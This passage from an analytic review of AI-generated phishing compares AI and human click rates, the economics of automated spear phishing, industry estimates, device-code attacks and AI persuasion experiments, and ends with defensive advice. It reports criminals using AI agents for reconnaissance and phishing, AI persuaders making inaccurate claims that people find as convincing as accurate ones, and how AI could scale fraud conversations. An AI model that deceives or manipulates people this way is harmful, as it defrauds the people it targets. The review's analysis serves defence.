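Other recent studies provide less direct evidence. Czybik and colleagues summarise a 2025 trial by Marie Weinz and colleagues, who sent phishing simulations to 36,699 people in several organisations. Click rates on AI emails passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and in some cases the AI emails did better than traditional ones. Weinz's team did not tailor emails to individuals, so the trial did not test the effect of personalisation. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written spear phishing less suspicious than real phishing emails from a public collection, and the better personalised an AI email was, the less they suspected it. However, the participants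 were rating emails, and the human examples were ordinary criminal phishing rather than emails written by experts.

### Why the winners differ

| Experiment | Who tailored messages to individuals | AI result | Human result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | Neither | 30–44% | 69–79% | Human |
| Bethany and colleagues | Neither | 12.2% | 10.9% | Close to a tie |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic emails | Neither | 3.7% | 4.1% | Tie |
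| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | AI only | 54% | 54% | Tie |
| Czybik and colleagues, spear phishing | Both | 10.0% | 24.2% | Human |
| Francia and colleagues | Both | 28% (intended clicks) | 21% (intended clicks) | Unclear |

Differences between recipients explain most of the variation in click rates across experiments, but not whether AI or human phishing emails got more clicks. Volunteers expecting marketing emails clicked far more often than staff who had just received a warning, whether AI or a human wrote the emails.

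Which side won depended largely on how much each tailored its emails and on the methods or instructions it had. In the two large university trials, neither the AI nor the human tailored the emails, and their results were close. In Heiding's 2023 study, the human won easily, but had a specialised method, while GPT-4 had one sentence of instructions. In 2024, tailoring helped the AI match experts who sent everyone the same email. In Braunschweig, tailored emails from even small models beat a generic human email. When humans also tailored their emails, an experienced researcher beat those small models, but novice students did no better than GPT-4.

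GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small open models in Braunschweig are all much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the human's win there may not hold against a current model. None of the experiments in the table shows whether AI or humans are better at phishing, because none compared a leading model with a skilled human when both could write individual emails to the same kind of target.

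## AI phishing in real attacks and AI persuasion

### What a click costs

An AI agent can make phishing more dangerous without writing better than an expert, because it is so cheap to run. In the Braunschweig university experiment, Czybik and colleagues put the cost of AI emails for 4,010 people at about $120: $20 for web searches and $100 for some 50 hours on a rented graphics processor. That is just under $0.03 per email. With a click rate of 10.0%, each click cost

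$0.03 / 0.100 = $0.30.

The human expert spent seven minutes on each email and had a click rate of 24.2%, so each click took

7 minutes / 0.242 ≈ 29 minutes.

The expert would have to work for about 62 cents an hour to match the AI's cost per click. Writing to all 4,010 people by hand would take around 468 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks.

Most criminals send everyone the same email instead of hiring an expert. That costs almost nothing, so they care how many clicks personalisation adds. Among employees with public information online, the AI's spear phishing had a click rate 4.5 percentage points higher than generic emails. A hundred AI emails would bring four or five extra clicks for about $3, or roughly 70 cents per extra click.

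These figures leave out the time the researchers spent building and testing their system, and the cost of web domains and a sending server. They also hold only if the emails arrive, and a criminal has to keep finding servers and domains that filters do not yet block.

People who click must also enter their data before the criminal can steal anything. If 44% of them do, as in Bethany and colleagues' trial, each set of data costs about 68 cents. The criminal must then get past any second login check and turn the account into money, which may take far more work than the email did.

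### Hoxhunt's forecast

In April 2025 Hoxhunt predicted that criminals would soon use spear-phishing agents on a large scale. But Baker and Cartier, writing for Hoxhunt in 2026, put the AI-generated share of attacks on its users at under 5% in every month up to November 2025. In samples of the phishing emails that users reported, the share with signs of AI was 4% in November, 56% in December and 40% in January.

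Baker and Cartier describe even the December emails as mostly more polished versions of familiar mass mailings, such as fake offers of free phones, bank warnings and unpaid invoices. Most were not what Hoxhunt had predicted. SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026) reported that Hoxhunt had not seen spear phishing by AI agents on a mass scale.

Hoxhunt found that automatic personalisation was fairly common but often failed, leaving a visible placeholder where the victim's details should have been. These errors were at least as common at the end of 2025 as at the start, which Baker and Cartier take as a sign that AI phishing "has not yet mastered personalization". This is weak evidence, because placeholders come from mail-merge software, which is much older than language models, and an agent that wrote each email from scratch would leave none. The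 number of failed placeholders is therefore a poor guide to how many successfully personalised emails got through.

The estimates of AI use also rest on indirect clues. Hoxhunt's analysts checked the emails and the web pages they linked to for hidden comments such as "Main Content", because language models tend to produce tidy code with descriptive labels. They also looked for emojis next to instructions, boxes with rounded corners or a thick coloured edge, and formal, error-free writing.

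This method misses AI use that leaves no mark on the email, such as researching targets or pasting plain text from a chatbot. It can also misclassify human work as AI-made, since web designers label their code too and many people write without errors. If the seller of a phishing kit uses AI once to design a template, every email that customers send with it may count as AI-made. Baker and Cartier accordingly describe the emails as "possibly executed via generative AI" in their methods section, but they call the same emails AI-generated in their summary.

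The November sample was smaller than the later ones, and the web edition of the report gives no sample sizes. If the November sample contained 100 emails, the true share could have been from about 1% to 10%. The low figures for earlier months make a fluke unlikely, but the "14x surge" in Hoxhunt's publicity is less precise than it sounds. A few very large holiday campaigns could also have produced much of the December peak.

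According to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026), the software company Kaseya concluded that criminals were already generating malicious emails with AI by default in 2025. Hoxhunt's figure for AI-generated phishing that year stayed under 5% until December. Both companies sell protection against phishing. Their estimates are so far apart that neither is a reliable measure of AI use across all phishing.

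### Signs of more automated attacks

Evidence from later in 2026 comes closer to Hoxhunt's forecast. The security company Huntress reported in June that device-code phishing had risen by 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. In this kind of attack, the victim enters a code from the criminal on a genuine Microsoft login page, which gives the criminal access to the account. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* links the growth to subscription services that provide ready-made phishing tools. One of them, EvilTokens, also uses AI to search stolen inboxes for conversations about wire transfers.

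One wave of these attacks began on 2 March 2026 and hit 344 organisations in five countries. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* describes lures including construction tenders, documents to sign and voicemail notices. No two were identical, which led Huntress to infer that criminals had used AI to personalise them, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026).

The inference is plausible, but ordinary software can also vary emails on a large scale. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a campaign on 1 June that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A script inserted details such as executives' names into two basic messages. Microsoft credits the campaign's reach to scripting and a bulk email service and does not mention AI. Huntress's lures seem to have varied more, so AI is a better explanation for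 them. However, the 1,380% figure measures the growth of one technique among Huntress's customers, not of AI phishing.

The AI company Anthropic can see directly how criminals use its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI to gather public information on targets, register web domains, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. People intervened mainly to refine the AI's instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies.

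This group used an agent much like the kind Hoxhunt had forecast, but for espionage against selected targets. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, not typical. Phishing may not be the main criminal use of AI. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya of an earlier Anthropic analysis, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. The most common use was writing malicious software, which 67.3% of the accounts did.

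### Total phishing and losses

Hoxhunt's percentages show that AI's share of phishing rose, but not whether the total amount of phishing did. Suppose employees report 100 phishing emails in November, four of them made with AI. If AI's share rises to 56% because criminals switch tools, the total can stay at 100. If the other 96 emails keep coming and the AI ones are extra, the total rises to 218.

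| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of AI in Hoxhunt's samples of reported phishing | 4% (November 2025) | 40% (January 2026) |
| Phishing websites reported worldwide | 971,181 (first quarter of 2026) | 1,069,681 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Phishing emails that Microsoft detected | 2.7 billion (April 2026) | 2.4 billion (June 2026) |
| Phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI | about 193,000 (2024) | 191,561 (2025) |

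The website counts come from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 425,808 new phishing sites for June, the most in any month since April 2023. June was still 29% below the April 2023 total of 597,789, which came five months after ChatGPT's release. APWG also counts email campaigns by their subject lines. That count fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, when Hoxhunt was still finding many AI emails, then recovered to 83,951 in the second quarter. Some of the fall may be artificial, because email systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to APWG.

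Phishing totals also depend on factors unrelated to AI. In March 2026, Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rented phishing tools to criminals. Phishing linked to the service fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026, and no single service replaced it at a similar scale. Tycoon2FA accounted for under 1% of the phishing Microsoft detects, so its decline explains little of the overall fall, but AI did not help its customers recover quickly.

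Losses are harder still to connect with AI emails. According to *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026), victims of phishing and spoofing reported losing $215 million that year, while complaints had fallen from nearly 300,000 in 2023. The loss figure understates the harm, because phishing is often the first step in a crime the FBI records under another name. One such crime is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money or information. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from it at $3 billion.

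The FBI also counted AI-related crime separately for the first time. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 such complaints, out of more than a million, and $20.877 billion in losses from all online crime. AI-related losses were $893 million, about 4% of that total. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, and that the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. Victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI. The FBI figures show that losses from online crime are rising, but not how much of the rise came from AI phishing.

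### AI persuasion in conversation

A phishing email usually has one chance to deceive its target, but many frauds continue as a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others in conversation. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations.

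In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the human and AI persuaders' effects against a neutral chat about a non-political subject.

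The human side included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI side used leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Human persuaders | Number | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
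|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. It tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write about as little and as slowly as the debaters did.

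Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were poor at telling when their partner had made things up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

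### From persuasion to fraud

Fraudsters would benefit from being able to hold persuasive conversations with many people at once. In business email compromise, the first message is usually meant to get a reply. Microsoft found that about 90% of these openers in the second quarter of 2026 were generic, such as asking whether someone was at their desk, and that few asked for money straight away. An AI could spare the fraudster from having to answer everyone who responds, replying to them all within seconds and adapting to each person's doubts.

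Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading limits the AI's value in politics but would matter little to a fraudster, who needs the victim to comply only once.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 people. Compared with a neutral chat, AI conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds but the worst of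 eight for getting people to sign. A debater's points on a 0–100 scale therefore can't be converted into an expected number of clicks.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a choice more like clicking a link. Between 22.4% and 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, depending on how the system presented the options, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Choosing a book is still much less risky than sending money to a stranger. The Save the Children donors, too, were giving away a bonus they had just received, to a charity they had probably heard of.

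All these participants had also agreed to take part in a study, but an employee can ignore a suspicious email, so a fraudster must get a reply before conversational skill matters. Fraudsters often rely on impersonating someone, such as the employee's boss, whereas the persuasion experiments relied on argument.

The results do little to explain why Hoxhunt's agent beat its red team in 2025. The AI's advantage over debaters came from long, fast replies full of claims, and a phishing email has little room for those. The persuasion research also doesn't settle how much personal facts help. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews one study that found tailored messages significantly more persuasive and another that found only small effects. In phishing, personal facts may work mainly by making an email look like part of the recipient's job, which doesn't require changing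 the recipient's opinion.

### Training and other defences

Hoxhunt argues that employers should answer AI phishing with frequent, adaptive training that uses AI. Baker and Cartier say that employees who switch to such a programme make 87% fewer malicious clicks and become six times better at recognising and reporting attacks within six months. They also say that 13% of users have reported at least one real attack at the start of training, 64% after a year and 71% after two.

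That last comparison is weaker than it looks because the figures count everyone who has reported a real attack since starting, so they would tend to rise with time even if training taught people nothing. The other figures compare employees before and after training, without a similar untrained group. People may also improve more at recognising Hoxhunt's simulations than at spotting real attacks.

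Independent trials with control groups have found much smaller benefits. In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues reported an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. Employees who received training after failing a simulation had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained ones, and most spent very little time on the material. In a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company, published in 2022, Daniele Lain and colleagues found that such training did not make people more resistant to phishing and could make them more likely to click. But they found that employees' reports helped the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, which supports Hoxhunt's emphasis on reporting.

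Neither trial tested Hoxhunt's programme, which may work better because it trains people more often and rewards them for reporting suspicious emails. A fair test would randomly assign employees to Hoxhunt's training, ordinary training or none, then test them with unfamiliar emails. It would also have to compare AI-written simulations with human-written ones to show whether using AI improves the training.

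The Braunschweig experiment is tentative evidence that training against generic phishing may not carry over to personalized emails. Click rates in the university's two 2024 training campaigns were 5.3% and 7.0%. In the later experiment, they were about 4% for generic emails but 10% for AI spear phishing. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff had become better at spotting standard phishing, but note that holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the lower click rate for generic emails.

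They recommend training people about personalised phishing but consider technical limits on the damage more reliable, because some people will always click. An employer can give each account access only to what its owner needs, divide its network so an intruder cannot move freely, and open risky files in an isolated environment. It can also require a second proof of identity at login, so a stolen password is not enough to get in.

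A second login check does not stop every attack. In device-code phishing, the victim completes the whole login for the criminal, including the second check. Huntress therefore advises employers to restrict how and where people can log in, watch what accounts do afterwards and cancel any access a criminal has gained. Fraud by conversation needs a different safeguard because a persuaded employee may make the payment without any break-in. Requiring a second person to confirm new bank details by calling a number already on file would protect the money even if the first employee was deceived.
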